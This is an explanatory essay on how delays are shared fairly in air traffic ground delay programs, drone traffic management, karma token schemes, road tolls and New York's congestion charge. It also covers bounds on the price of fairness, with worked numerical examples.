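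Vossen and colleagues looked for this bias in eight ground delay programs at Boston's Logan Airport in the first four months of 2001. They calculated each airline's average delay with the actual exemptions and without any. The exemptions added 11.7 minutes per flight for one major airline and 18.2 minutes for a smaller one.

Their correction keeps the exemptions but counts them against the airline that benefits. It first runs ration by schedule as if no flight were exempt, which gives each airline an ideal set of slots. It then fixes the slots of the exempt flights and distributes the others to minimize the sum of squared differences in position between each airline's first slot and its ideal first slot, its second and its ideal second, and so on. An airline with many exempt flights therefore gets later slots for its other flights.

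When Vossen and colleagues applied this method to the Boston programs, the bias fell from 11.7 minutes to 3.4 for the major airline and from 18.2 to 5.4 for the smaller one. The overall distribution of delays changed little, but one medium-sized airline had many more delays of three hours or more. About 60% of its flights were exempt and it had only about 18 flights per program, so a few flights had to make up for all the others. The correction can't help in the six-flight example because A's only remaining flight is due at 9:00 and none of B's flights could take its slot.

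Correcting unfairness between airlines can create very long delays for particular flights. Vossen and colleagues suggest that a limit on the longest delay would be easy to add. They leave open whether an airline that loses at one airport gains at another. If so, the case for correcting each program separately would be weaker.

### Drones without a timetable

Airlines publish their schedules months ahead, but a company that delivers packages by drone may not know where its next flight is going until minutes before take-off. A drone may also cross many small congested regions on one trip, so it could have to queue ten times instead of twice.

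Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) studied both difficulties in *Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Air Traffic Flow Management*. They simulated deliveries by four companies in Toulouse, using data from an Airbus simulator. Their program divided the sky into blocks one kilometre square and 65 metres high, each with room for one drone, and planned in one-minute steps. It minimised the sum of weighted delay, in which a minute in the air counted as three on the ground, and a penalty for unfairness.

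One version of the penalty counted *reversals*, cases where a drone enters a block before another that was due there first. (*Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, a 2025 paper on self-driving vehicles, uses the same kind of count at a junction without traffic lights.) With 25 flights an hour from each departure site and no penalty, there were 0.54 reversals per flight. A light penalty reduced this to 0.23 without raising the cost of delay. Evidently, many plans tie for the lowest cost, so the program can choose a fairer one among them. A very heavy penalty reduced reversals to 0.03 per flight but raised the cost of delay by 19%.

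The other version penalised time-order deviation, and the two goals partly conflict. Penalising reversals increased the average deviation by up to 17%. Penalising deviation somewhat reduced the number of reversals in most cases, and with a high enough weight it cut the spread of deviations across flights by 27%. Chin and colleagues think deviation may be the better measure in practice because it limits the damage from a badly chosen weight. A program can always eliminate reversals by making everybody wait, as in the first row of the storm table, but extra waiting never reduces time-order deviation.

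Both kinds of unfairness generally increased when waiting in the air was penalized more heavily relative to waiting on the ground. A drone that hovers outside a busy block disturbs the order only from that point on. If the penalty for hovering is too high, the drone has to wait before take-off instead and arrives late at every block on its route, including uncongested ones.

To study market share, Chin and colleagues divided the flights between two companies. Both wanted low time-order deviation, but the program gave the second company's deviation twice the weight of the first's. Both companies fared better when the first was large and the second small, because the program could favour a few flights without hurting many others. In a related test, the first company's deviation fell when its weight was higher than its competitor's and rose when its weight was lower. If companies could set their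 own weights, each would have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared about deviation.

The most realistic tests dropped the assumption that every flight is known in advance. The program planned only the flights due to leave in the next 15 or five minutes, then kept those plans fixed. The shorter the period, the higher the cost of delay and the time-order deviation. Planning one flight at a time was worst on both measures. Chin and colleagues conclude that reversals were unaffected overall, although without a fairness penalty both the 15-minute and five-minute plans had fewer reversals than the plan made with full information. Fixed plans prevent some reshuffling, so they can preserve the order while making delays worse.

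A flight that files after planning has begun is a *pop-up*. In *Efficient and Fair Traffic Flow Management for On-demand Air Mobility*, Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compare fitting pop-ups into the remaining gaps immediately with making them wait for the next round of planning. When pop-ups are common, planning at short intervals and fitting them in immediately works best. When they are rare, longer intervals are acceptable, provided that pop-ups don't have to wait. Either way, a pop-up can't displace a drone that filed earlier. The earlier drone has priority because it filed first, which is a much weaker reason than having sold tickets months ago.

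### Incumbents and phantom flights

Keeping the original order is only as fair as the way agents got their places in it. At a busy airport, established airlines may hold the most convenient times, leaving newcomers with the rest. In *Tradeoffs between Efficiency and Fairness in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management*, Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020) warn that drone traffic systems that ignore fairness will benefit first movers and large operators. Giving priority to whoever files first would not remove that advantage.

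Flights due late in the day also wait longer than those due at the start, because the queue keeps growing during a long program. Vossen and colleagues note that airlines often cancel flights that face more than two hours of delay, so an airline whose flights come late in a severe program may get very few slots it can use. They mention an alternative that gives each airline slots spread over the whole period, in proportion to its scheduled flights. But some airlines would then get slots before any of their aircraft could arrive, so the rule needs adjustments that bring it closer to ration by schedule.

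Both rules reward airlines for scheduling more flights. Suppose airline B adds a fourth flight to the six-flight example, also due at 9:05, and plans to cancel it if there is fog. Ration by schedule gives the extra flight the 9:20 slot and delays every flight behind it by ten minutes. B then cancels the extra flight, moves B2 into its slot, and moves B3 into B2's old slot.

| | A's total delay in minutes | B's total delay in minutes |
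|---|---|---|
| Three flights each | 25 | 40 |
| After B adds a flight and cancels it | 45 | 20 |

The same six flights land in the same six slots, but B has shifted 20 minutes of delay to A. Compression makes this easier to exploit, because the rule that encourages airlines to report cancellations also lets them benefit from flights they never needed.

Defenders can reply that scheduling a flight it doesn't intend to operate is expensive for an airline. The airline has to publish the flight, sell tickets, find an aircraft and crew, and then look after the passengers when it cancels. This argument is strong against flights added only to exploit bad weather, but weaker against an airline that schedules more flights than the airport can handle and expects some to fail. It hardly applies to drones, since filing a plan costs almost nothing. Chin and colleagues warn that drone operators may file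 fake missions or exaggerate the limits of their vehicles.

Another reply is that regulators should reduce excessive schedules before the day of travel, and leave ration by schedule to deal with the weather. The FAA has tried this at Chicago O'Hare. The FAA (2026) concluded in March that airlines had proposed more summer flights than the airport could sustain, and held proceedings to reduce them. Only about 75% of O'Hare's flights had been on time the previous summer. The agency said that when disruptions there spread to other airports, it must resort to tools that include ground delay programs.

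When the FAA does cut schedules in advance, it does not have to follow the order of arrival. During the 2025 government shutdown, it was short of controllers and ordered airlines to fly less at 40 major airports. *FAA Issues Emergency Order Restricting Air Carrier Operations at 40 Airports*, an alert from the American Association of Airport Executives, reports that each carrier had to reduce its own daily schedule. This made sense for a shortage that would last for days. Each airline could choose which flights to drop, and none could avoid the cuts just because its flights were due early.

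Defenders also point out that airlines have accepted the original order, and Vossen and colleagues write that acceptance by the parties is the ultimate test of a standard. The order is public, easy to check and hard for an official to manipulate. Consent is a weaker argument when some of the people affected had no part in the agreement, such as passengers or an airline that wants to start flying next year. Still, even researchers who study rival rules may use ration by schedule as their baseline, as Bertsimas and colleagues did when they applied alpha-fairness to four airlines.

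### Practice in 2026

The FAA still uses ground delay programs, and its official description of them requires an "equitable assignment of delays to all system users". According to NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, the FAA now runs them all as Unified Delay Programs, a format that replaced two earlier ones. If an aircraft already has a departure time from a ground delay program or an airspace flow program, controllers should not delay it further, except through approved measures to keep aircraft spaced apart. A *ground stop*, which keeps a whole category of flights on the ground, overrides every other program and usually comes with little warning.

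EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that manages air traffic flow across the European network, has long followed a similar principle called first planned, first served. Its software ranks flights by when they would have reached the congested airport or region without restrictions, and converts each flight's slot there into a take-off time. If several restrictions apply to the same flight, the one that causes the longest delay determines its take-off time, and the other congested places have to fit the flight in. This resembles the idea behind time-order deviation, that a flight should expect to wait for the worst bottleneck on its route but not for each one in turn.

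The biggest recent change in the United States is a planning tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence* (2026) announced that the government gave Air Space Intelligence the contract for SMART and the new data system that supports it in June 2026. SMART uses artificial intelligence to predict weather and traffic, and it recommends changes to routes and schedules. Human controllers remain responsible for safety, according to *Flying* magazine.

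The FAA introduced SMART over Washington, DC, on September 21. The tool is part of an $875 million effort, according to Rose's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). By mid-November the FAA had extended it to all 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic, despite concerns in Congress about testing and oversight, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports that, in early results, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. That is only three or four flights a day, too few to show how a national system will affect delay or who will bear it.

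SMART could also change what the original order means. Airways' *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* describes a tool that rebalances schedules before departure, and officials hope to predict conditions up to six months ahead. Suppose an airline follows a recommendation to move a flight from 9:00 to 9:20, and fog then delays it until 9:40. If ration by schedule used the new timetable, it would count 20 minutes of delay and rank the flight behind others that were originally due after it. The airline would have done better to refuse the recommendation, unless the FAA let the flight keep its earlier place in line.

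## The case for taking turns or paying compensation

An airline that loses its place in line at one foggy airport may gain at another the following week. Many people would judge how it fares over a whole season rather than on a single morning. On this view, a long delay can be fair if everyone takes a turn waiting, or if those who gain compensate whoever waits.

### A rota for the long road

Suppose the hundred drivers make the same trip every working day, and the allocator divides them into ten groups that take turns on the long road. In ten days, each driver makes nine trips of 54 minutes and one of 108, for an average of 59.4 minutes, compared with 60 at equilibrium. The rota is therefore a Pareto improvement over ten days, although on any single day the drivers on the long road are worse off than at equilibrium. Rawls's objection to weighing one person's losses against another's gains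 doesn't apply, because each driver saves more time on the nine short trips than they lose on the long one.

The rota may still not be worthwhile. A driver who minds losing a minute more than 1.125 times as much as they value saving one would rather spend 60 minutes on the road every day. But this depends on what each driver prefers for themselves, so an allocator could ask them.

Drawing ten names by lot each morning would give the same average in the long run, but differences between drivers would even out slowly. After ten days, about 35% of drivers would not yet have taken the long road, and 7% would have taken it at least three times. A driver does worse than at equilibrium if more than one trip in nine is on the long road, and nearly 30% of drivers would still be in that position after 250 working days. A rota avoids this, as does a rule that always sends the drivers who have taken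 the long road least often.

A fixed rota doesn't account for what drivers have to do on a given day. Suppose each driver has two urgent days in ten, when a minute on the road matters six times as much as on an ordinary day. The average trip is then equivalent to 120 ordinary-day minutes at equilibrium and 118.8 under a fixed rota. If drivers took their long trips only on ordinary days, the average would fall to 113.4, a reduction more than five times as large as the fixed rota's.

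Drivers with these preferences would want to go much further. The cost is lowest, at 98.4, if each of them takes the long road six days in ten and saves the short road for urgent days, when it would be nearly empty and the trip would take only 24 minutes. The average trip would then last 74.4 minutes, so an allocator who only counted minutes would rate the drivers' favorite arrangement very poorly.

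### How karma works

The allocator can't see which drivers are in a hurry, and drivers who only had to say so would all claim to be. *Karma* is a way around this problem. It is a token that agents earn by yielding a resource and spend to get priority later, and they can't buy or sell it. On the two roads, it could work like this:

1. Each morning, every driver privately judges how urgent the trip is.
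2. Drivers bid for one of the 90 places on the short road, using any number of the tokens they hold.
3. The 90 highest bidders get the places, and each pays the lowest winning bid.
4. The system divides the tokens it has collected equally among all hundred drivers, so the total in circulation never changes.

If the lowest winning bid is ten tokens, the system collects 900 and gives each driver nine. Drivers who took the short road lose one token overall, and those who took the long road gain nine. One long trip therefore pays for nine short ones, the same ratio as in the rota, but drivers choose when to take the long trip. The allocator still has to decide how many places to offer.

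Tokens have no use outside the system, so their value depends on how other people bid. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2022) model this as a game in which randomly paired agents from a large population compete for something only one of them can have, such as the right to cross a junction first. They prove that the game has a *stationary Nash equilibrium*, in which the distribution of tokens across the population stays the same.

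In the main example, waiting usually does an agent 1 unit of harm but occasionally does 10, and agents can often predict an urgent day the day before. At equilibrium, they bid little on ordinary days and more on urgent ones. Agents who are short of tokens and expect an urgent day tomorrow bid nothing today.

### Equal access and equal reward

Two drivers on the rota each take the long road one day in ten. If one driver's turn falls on a quiet Friday and the other's on the morning of a job interview, they have had equal access to the short road but not equal benefit from it. Elokda and colleagues measure both kinds of equality. *Access fairness* depends on how much the share of contests won varies between agents. *Reward fairness* depends on how much agents' average reward varies, so calculating it requires knowing how urgent each contest was.

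A simulation of 200 agents in 1,000 contests each compared karma with three other rules. Strict turn-taking gave the most equal access. An all-knowing planner who always served the more urgent agent gave the lowest total cost, and a coin toss did poorly on every measure. When agents cared enough about the future, karma's total cost was close to the planner's, and karma was much fairer on both measures of fairness, without requiring agents to reveal how urgent they were.

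These results depend on how patient the agents are. In the version where the winner pays the loser directly, agents who care only about the present bid everything they have. One agent at a time then ends up with all the tokens, and the outcome is no better than a coin toss. Sharing payments among everyone prevents this and preserves some turn-taking. At the other extreme, agents who value the distant future as much as today bid a single token when they are in a hurry and nothing otherwise. Many bids then tie, which makes access much less equal.

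When half the agents were patient and half were not, the patient ones saved more tokens and won somewhat more often. A small tax that rose with the square of an agent's balance and was redistributed equally removed most of the gap. This matters if patience reflects skill at the game, since a public road shouldn't reward people for being good at bidding.

Karma and the planner differ most over agents who are often in a hurry. Elokda and colleagues added a group that made up a tenth of the population and was in a hurry half the time, while everyone else was in a hurry a tenth of the time. The planner let this group win 68% of its contests. Under karma it won 43.6%, less than the 50.7% that the others won. Whether karma's result is fair depends on why the group is in a hurry. It seems fair to people who always leave home late, but unfair to nurses whose shifts start at a fixed time.

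### Karma at rush hour and in experiments

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a morning commute in which 9,000 drivers have to pass one bottleneck. The scheme reserves a fifth of the bottleneck's capacity for a fast lane that never has a queue. Drivers choose which quarter of an hour to leave in and bid karma for the fast lane in that period. Those who lose join the slow lane.

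In Elokda and colleagues' simulation, karma cut the average time spent queuing by about 20% and the average cost of travel, which includes arriving early or late, by about 30%. An ideal toll on the fast lane achieved almost the same reductions. The fall in queuing matches the fast lane's share of capacity, because the slow lane is as congested as before. The larger fall in cost comes from giving the fast lane to drivers on their urgent days. Elokda and colleagues also prove that every type of driver does better than with no scheme if everyone wants to arrive at the same time.

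Giving more tokens to people who travelled at the edges of the rush hour worked better still, reducing queuing by 36% compared with the toll, because it also spread out traffic in the slow lane. That toll applied only to the fast lane, so the result doesn't show that karma would beat a toll on the whole road.

Real people may not bid as the theory assumes. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 400 people recruited online, in groups of 20. Each person began with nine tokens and played 50 rounds against random opponents. In every round, players saw how many points winning was worth to them and had ten seconds to bid. Their pay depended on their points.

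Nineteen of the 20 groups scored more in total than they would have under random allocation. Gains reached 17%, but the average gain was well below what the theory predicts. The most common mistake was bidding too much when little was at stake. Results were about as good when players could bid only nothing or half their tokens, so a practical system could be very simple.

Elokda and colleagues report that 90% of participants did better than under random allocation and 80% did better than under turn-taking. These figures compare people at the same rank, such as the third-lowest tenth under karma and under random allocation, so they don't mean that only one person in ten lost out. The typical member of that tenth under karma scored 2.2% less than random allocation would have given them on average, so about a quarter of players fell short of that average. The worst results came mostly from people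 who stopped playing, for whom the computer bid zero. A city would have to decide what happens to residents who never learn to use the system.

American food banks already use something close to karma. The national network Feeding America gives them shares to bid for donated food, and at the end of each day it redistributes the shares spent according to how many people each food bank serves. In *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) note that food banks spend only a small part of their shares each day and save the rest for times when other donations are scarce. But food banks have staff who can plan their bids, so they can use such a system more easily than commuters can.

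### Fairness over the long run

If an allocation happens only once, an allocator can do little to find out who needs the resource most. Elokda and colleagues cite Aanund Hylland's 1980 theorem on rules that waste nothing and never give anyone a reason to lie about their preferences. When there are at least three possible outcomes and no money is used, the only such rules pick a person by lot, give that person their favourite outcome, and let others decide only where that person is indifferent.

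When drivers compete repeatedly, being honest about urgency becomes worthwhile. In one example, a fast lane has room for half the drivers on each of two days. Each driver has one token, good for one entry, and each day's trip is equally likely to be urgent or not. If using the fast lane is worth more than three times as much on an urgent trip as on a non-urgent one, a driver's best plan on the first day is to use the token only if the trip is urgent, whatever the other drivers do.

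Elokda and colleagues propose *long-run Nash welfare* as the aim for such systems. It applies Nash's bargaining rule to what people receive on average over time, not to a single day. The allocator maximises

Σ wᵢ log(r̄ᵢ − r̄ᵢ⁰),

where r̄ᵢ is person i's average reward over the long run, r̄ᵢ⁰ is what that person would get without the scheme, and wᵢ is a weight that is normally the same for everyone.

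Suppose two drivers compete every day for one place in a fast lane, and each is in a hurry on half of all days, independently of the other. Driver A says the place is worth 1 on an ordinary day and 3 on an urgent one, while Driver B says 10 and 30.

| Rule | A's average reward | B's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1 | 10 |
| Maximise the sum | 0 | 20 |
| Maximise long-run Nash welfare | 1.25 | 12.5 |

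Maximising the sum gives B the place every day. Long-run Nash welfare gives it to whoever is in a hurry, and tosses a coin if both or neither are. Each driver then gets 25% more than from coin tosses alone. B's larger numbers make no difference, so B has no reason to exaggerate them. If the allocator applied Nash's rule to each day separately, it would toss a coin every time. The gain comes entirely from letting each driver give up ordinary days in return for urgent ones.

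The same contrast appears in Elokda and colleagues' rush-hour example. All drivers have the same average urgency, but some have rare emergencies while others feel the same mild urgency every day. If the sum is maximised, the drivers with steady urgency never get into the priority lanes, because someone else is always in a greater hurry. Long-run Nash welfare gives them fewer places at the most popular times and more at other times, so everyone gains.

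Elokda and colleagues prove that a karma equilibrium can achieve this optimum under a condition they call *Nash balance*. This condition holds, for instance, when places are so scarce that people get one only at their own most urgent moments. Places on the short road aren't that scarce, since 90 of the hundred drivers use it each day. Karma would still reach the optimum there if all drivers had the same pattern of urgent and ordinary days, but it might not if their patterns differed.

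The main weakness of this approach is that it deliberately avoids comparing one person's urgency with another's. It treats a driver who is late for dinner the same as one who is taking a child to hospital, if each is having the most urgent day of their month. Elokda and colleagues suggest larger weights for people such as emergency carers, but then somebody has to decide whose needs count for more, which the approach was meant to avoid.

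### Paying the people who wait

Drivers can be repaid with money the same day. Suppose the allocator holds drivers to the optimum by charging a toll on the short road. The toll is worth 54 minutes of a driver's time, which is the delay that each driver there adds to other people's trips. Travel time and toll together are then equivalent to 108 minutes on either road.

The toll raises the equivalent of 4,860 minutes. If the allocator divides this equally among all hundred drivers, each receives 48.6 minutes, and everyone's net cost is 59.4. Drivers on the long road get slightly more than the 48 minutes they lose, and those on the short road pay a net 5.4 minutes to save six. If the allocator keeps the money, everyone's cost is 108 minutes, and the toll leaves all hundred drivers far worse off. Even with the refund, spending 1.3% of the revenue on cameras and billing would use up the gain.

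The allocator could get the same result with less money by paying each driver on the long road the value of 54 minutes and charging all hundred drivers the value of 5.4 minutes each. The payments would total only 540 minutes' worth of money. But drivers who never asked for the scheme would have to pay into it, and the compensation might attract people who had no need to make the trip.

These calculations assume that everyone values time alike. Suppose instead that five drivers value a minute at 10 cents, 75 at 25 cents and 20 at a dollar. A toll of $13.50 now keeps 90 drivers on the short road. It raises $1,215, enough to refund $12.15 to each of the 100 drivers. The table shows how much each driver gains or loses per trip compared with the equilibrium.

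| Value of a minute | Road taken | Without a refund | With an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | long | loses $4.80 | gains $7.35 |
| 25 cents | either | loses $12.00 | gains $0.15 |
| $1 | short | loses $7.50 | gains $4.65 |

Without a refund, only drivers who value their time at more than $2.25 a minute, or $135 an hour, would gain. With an equal refund, everybody gains. Drivers who value a minute at less than 25 cents gain by taking the long road and keeping the refund, and those who value it more gain by paying. Drivers who value a minute at about 25 cents gain the least, and they barely care which road they take.

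Even with the refund, drivers do not have equal access, because the same five people take the long road every day. If they value a minute at 10 cents because they are poor, richer drivers are in effect buying their time. Each of the five would still choose the toll over the equilibrium, so the scheme should be acceptable to someone who cares only whether people are better off by their own standards. But someone who thinks a public road should be open to all on the same terms would prefer the rota, even though it leaves the five with less than the toll does.

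Elokda and colleagues found the same divide when they simulated tolls on the fast lane at the bottleneck. A fifth of their drivers had high incomes and valued time six times as much as the rest. Under the toll, these drivers took every place in the fast lane and never queued, while low-income drivers queued for 37 minutes on average and gained nothing. Under karma, both groups got places in proportion to their numbers and had the same average wait. The simulation exaggerates how much the toll helps the rich, because it counts their shorter trips but not the money they pay. It also includes no refunds, so it is evidence only against tolls whose revenue is not returned to drivers.

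Some economists would issue travel credits that people can sell, so that a driver who gives up a place receives money directly from whoever takes it. Elokda and colleagues object that wealthier drivers would still end up with most of the places. Karma prevents this by banning sales, but the ban also stops some trades that both sides would want.

### New York's congestion charge

New York has charged most drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan since January 2025. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that drivers pay $9 at peak times to drive south of 60th Street, and that the revenue funds public transit. The original plan was for $15, which Elokda and colleagues call an already cautious estimate of the price that would eliminate congestion. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) recounts how the state's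 governor paused the scheme and then revived it at the lower price.

Traffic has moved faster since the charge began. In *A Congestion Pricing Victory Lap*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns for the charge, Kessler (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research paper that found speeds inside the zone rose 11%. Kessler adds that speeds have also risen outside the zone, so some drivers gain without paying.

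At 11% higher speeds, a drive that took an hour takes about 54 minutes. For a driver who spends an hour in the zone per $9 charge, saving six minutes is worth the money only if they value their time at $90 an hour or more. Counting only the time saved in the zone, most drivers who pay are probably worse off, as theory predicts when they don't get the money back. Time saved outside the zone would reduce their loss.

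The city instead compensates people by improving its trains. *Work begins on $1.9 billion NYC subway upgrade* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the charge is helping to fund a $1.9 billion replacement of subway signals and track, some of it dating from the 1930s. This may be fairer than an equal refund to drivers if the people who most need help already travel by train. But it does little for night-shift workers who have to drive because no train runs nearby, and they have the strongest claim to compensation. A discount on the charge would help them more directly.

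The charge has done better politically than its critics expected. A federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's attempt to end it was unlawful. Nessen reports that in November 2026 the same administration offered $100 million in grants that other large cities can use for congestion charges and similar projects.

### Where burdens don't even out

Rotation can't compensate someone who makes the trip only once. A tourist who draws the long road loses 48 minutes and won't return for the nine faster trips. Choosing by lot gives the tourist a fair chance beforehand, but does nothing for those who lose. Karma also works badly, because a visitor has no reason to save tokens. If every newcomer gets a starting balance, regular drivers will want to register again as newcomers. Money suits this case best, since a refund can be given the same day and doesn't require a return trip.

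Later gains can't make up for some losses. Nine trips that are six minutes shorter don't compensate a patient who misses an organ transplant. Karma lets people avoid their worst days only if they have saved enough tokens, and an emergency can come the day after someone has spent them. A sensible scheme would therefore exempt ambulances and similar cases, and use turn-taking only for delays that people can absorb.

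Schemes that cover several resources at once raise a similar concern. Elokda and colleagues show that, in theory, everyone gains if people can use tokens from one resource to get another. But they worry that if heating and transport shared the same tokens, some poor households might damage their health by accepting colder homes in exchange for faster journeys. They suggest that cities may want to keep essential goods separate.

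Banning the sale of tokens doesn't remove every advantage of wealth. Karma rewards people who can wait, and a consultant who sets their own hours can earn tokens on any morning when they aren't in a hurry. A cleaner who loses pay for arriving late may have no such mornings. In the simulations with frequently urgent agents, people like this cleaner won less than half the time. In many cities, the people who struggle to pay tolls will also struggle to wait. An allocator could give them extra tokens or a larger refund, but would first have to find out who they are.

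## How much extra delay does fairness cost?

Keeping all hundred drivers on the short road takes 60 minutes (1%) more in total than sending ten of them the long way. An allocator who cares mainly about the total might accept that increase to spare ten people a 48-minute loss. If protecting the worst-off usually added 50% to the total, far fewer allocators would agree to it. How much the two sides disagree in practice therefore depends on how much delay fairness adds.

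Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), proposed a general measure. The *price of fairness* is the share of the best achievable total benefit that an allocator loses by adopting a fair allocation:

(best total − fair total) / best total.

In their 2012 article, Bertsimas and colleagues added a measure of how much fairness is lost in pursuing efficiency. The *price of efficiency* is the percentage by which the worst-off agent's benefit falls short of the most the allocator could guarantee to everyone.

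On the two data links that one long flow shares with two short ones, the greatest possible throughput is 2. Proportional fairness achieves 5/3, so its price of fairness is 17%, and max-min fairness achieves 3/2, so its price of fairness is 25%. The long flow gets 1/2 under max-min fairness but only 1/3 under proportional fairness, so proportional fairness has a price of efficiency of 33%. Maximising throughput leaves the long flow with nothing, which is a price of efficiency of 100%.

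### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas and colleagues proved that for n agents, the price of fairness is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness.

The limits are 25% and 36% for four agents, and 81% and 96% for a hundred. The theorems assume that no benefit is negative and that every agent could reach the same maximum if the others' interests didn't matter. They also assume that the set of achievable benefits is closed, bounded and *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two achievable allocations is also achievable.

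The proof for proportional fairness scales benefits so that every agent's maximum is 1. Let fᵢ be agent i's benefit under proportional fairness. No change from this allocation brings total percentage gains above the total percentage losses, so for any achievable allocation u, the ratios uᵢ/fᵢ add up to at most n, the number of agents. This sum weights each unit of agent i's benefit by 1/fᵢ. Some achievable allocation gives agent i its maximum of 1, so 1/fᵢ is at most n, and fᵢ is at least 1/n.

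An allocator who wants the greatest total benefit gives the budget first to the agents who need the least of it per unit of benefit. Suppose the budget is just enough to bring m agents to their maximum benefit of 1, for a total of m. The amounts these agents need average at most n/m, so their fair benefits average at least m/n and add up to at least m²/n. The other n − m agents have fair benefits of at least 1/n each. The fair total is therefore at least (m² + n − m)/n. As a share of the best total m, this is (m + n/m − 1)/n, which has its minimum of (2√n − 1)/n when m is √n.

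A network doesn't have to be very strange to lose this much. Suppose ten links in a row, each with capacity 1, carry one short flow apiece, and ninety long flows cross all ten. Proportional fairness gives each short flow a rate of 1/10 and each long flow 1/100, for a total of 1.9. Serving only the short flows would give a total of 10, so fairness reduces the total by 81%. The loss is large because agents differ so much in how much of the resource they need for the same benefit. Each unit that a long flow sends displaces ten units of short flows, and nine tenths of the agents are long flows.

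The 2012 article covers every positive α. The price of fairness is at most 1 minus the smallest value, for x between 1 and n, of

(x^(1+1/α) + n − x) / (x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x).

A similar formula limits the price of efficiency. The table gives the largest possible losses under both.

| α | Share of total lost, 4 agents | Share of worst-off agent's benefit lost, 4 agents | Share of total lost, 100 agents | Share of worst-off agent's benefit lost, 100 agents |
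|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 83% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% | 81% | 98% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 90% | 82% |
| infinity | 36% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Bertsimas and colleagues recommend an α of about 1 for losing at most 20% of the total. They seem to have read this value roughly from a graph, since with four agents, the formula allows a loss of 25% when α is 1. Keeping the loss within 20% requires an α of about 0.6.

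Cao, Ding and Granot found in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) that the limit for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number. The worst case needs √n agents who can benefit from little of the resource. When √n isn't whole, the older proof in effect counts one agent as needing both a little and a lot. The corrected limit is 6.7% instead of 8.6% for two agents, and 16.7% instead of 17.9% for three, which the two-link network reaches. The figures for four and a hundred agents don't change.

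These limits are for the worst case, and a hundred commuters with similar needs are far from it. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) studies agents whose benefits are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and suggests that max-min fairness may reduce their total benefit only slightly because they are similar.

Partial fairness also reduces the total benefit much less in the worst case. If an allocator used the fair allocation half the time and the one with the greatest total the other half, every agent would get at least half its fair benefit, and the total would be at least half the maximum, however many agents there were. In the network with ninety long flows, the loss would fall from 81% to about 40%. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (2026) proves a related result for a more complicated matching problem, in which a partial fairness guarantee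 reduces the total by no more than a constant factor.

### From benefits to delay

The theorems concern benefits, so the price of fairness they limit depends on how the allocator converts delay into benefit. Suppose the long road takes 60 minutes. The lexicographic rule sends one driver that way and saves a total of 59.4 minutes, while the optimum sends fifty and saves 1,500. If benefit means time saved compared with the equilibrium, the rule's price of fairness is 96%. If it means 240 minutes minus the trip time, the price is 7%, and if it means a whole day minus the trip time, the price is 1%. In all three cases, drivers spend 32% more time on the road under the rule than at the optimum. A low price of fairness therefore does not show that the extra delay is small unless the baseline is known.

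This example also violates the assumption of convexity, because on a single morning each driver takes one road or the other and can't get an average of the two. If the drivers took turns, with fifty on each road every day, each would save 15 minutes a day on average. That is the best possible result for both the worst-off driver and the total, so the price of fairness would be zero.

Without convexity, the loss from fairness can far exceed these limits. Suppose an airport has to choose one of three plans. One saves airline A 100 minutes and B one minute, another saves B 100 and A one, and the third saves each airline 11. Both proportional and max-min fairness choose the third plan, which saves 22 minutes in total instead of 101. That is a loss of 78%, while the limits for two agents are 6.7% for proportional fairness and 11% for max-min fairness. If the airport can alternate between the first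 two plans, each airline saves 50.5 minutes on average and fairness adds no delay.

Bertsimas and colleagues note that a lottery between allocations makes the set of expected benefits convex. But a lottery satisfies only people who judge fairness by expected benefits. People who judge it by what each driver or airline gets on the day will find that fairness causes a greater loss of efficiency than the theorems' upper bounds.

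The assumption that every agent has the same maximum benefit is also doubtful for delay. Cao and colleagues point out that an allocator can rescale benefits that only express preferences, but not benefits in minutes that the allocator wants to compare. They prove that the possible loss grows as the maximums become more unequal. It is greatest when one agent could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

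### Four airlines on two days of bad weather

To estimate how much delay fairness would add in practice, Bertsimas and colleagues used the schedules of four airlines with about 4,000 flights a day between 54 airports. They chose two days, one in May 2005 and one in July 2006, when bad weather had disrupted traffic across the United States. Their program decided when each flight should reach each airport and each region of airspace, within capacity limits, and counted each minute of delay in the air as 1.5 minutes of delay on the ground. The table shows savings relative to ration by schedule.

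| α | Minutes saved by airlines 1, 2, 3 and 4 in May | Total | Minutes saved by airlines 1, 2, 3 and 4 in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0; 990; 990; 2,250 | 4,230 | 1,537.5; 0; 1,800; 0 | 3,337.5 |
| 0.5 | 802.5; 862.5; 862.5; 1,492.5 | 4,020 | 802.5; 675; 960; 735 | 3,172.5 |
| 1 | 892.5; 922.5; 922.5; 1,215 | 3,952.5 | 795; 735; 870; 765 | 3,165 |
| 2 | 930; 945; 945; 1,087.5 | 3,907.5 | 795; 757.5; 825; 772.5 | 3,150 |
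| infinity | 967.5 each | 3,870 | 787.5 each | 3,150 |

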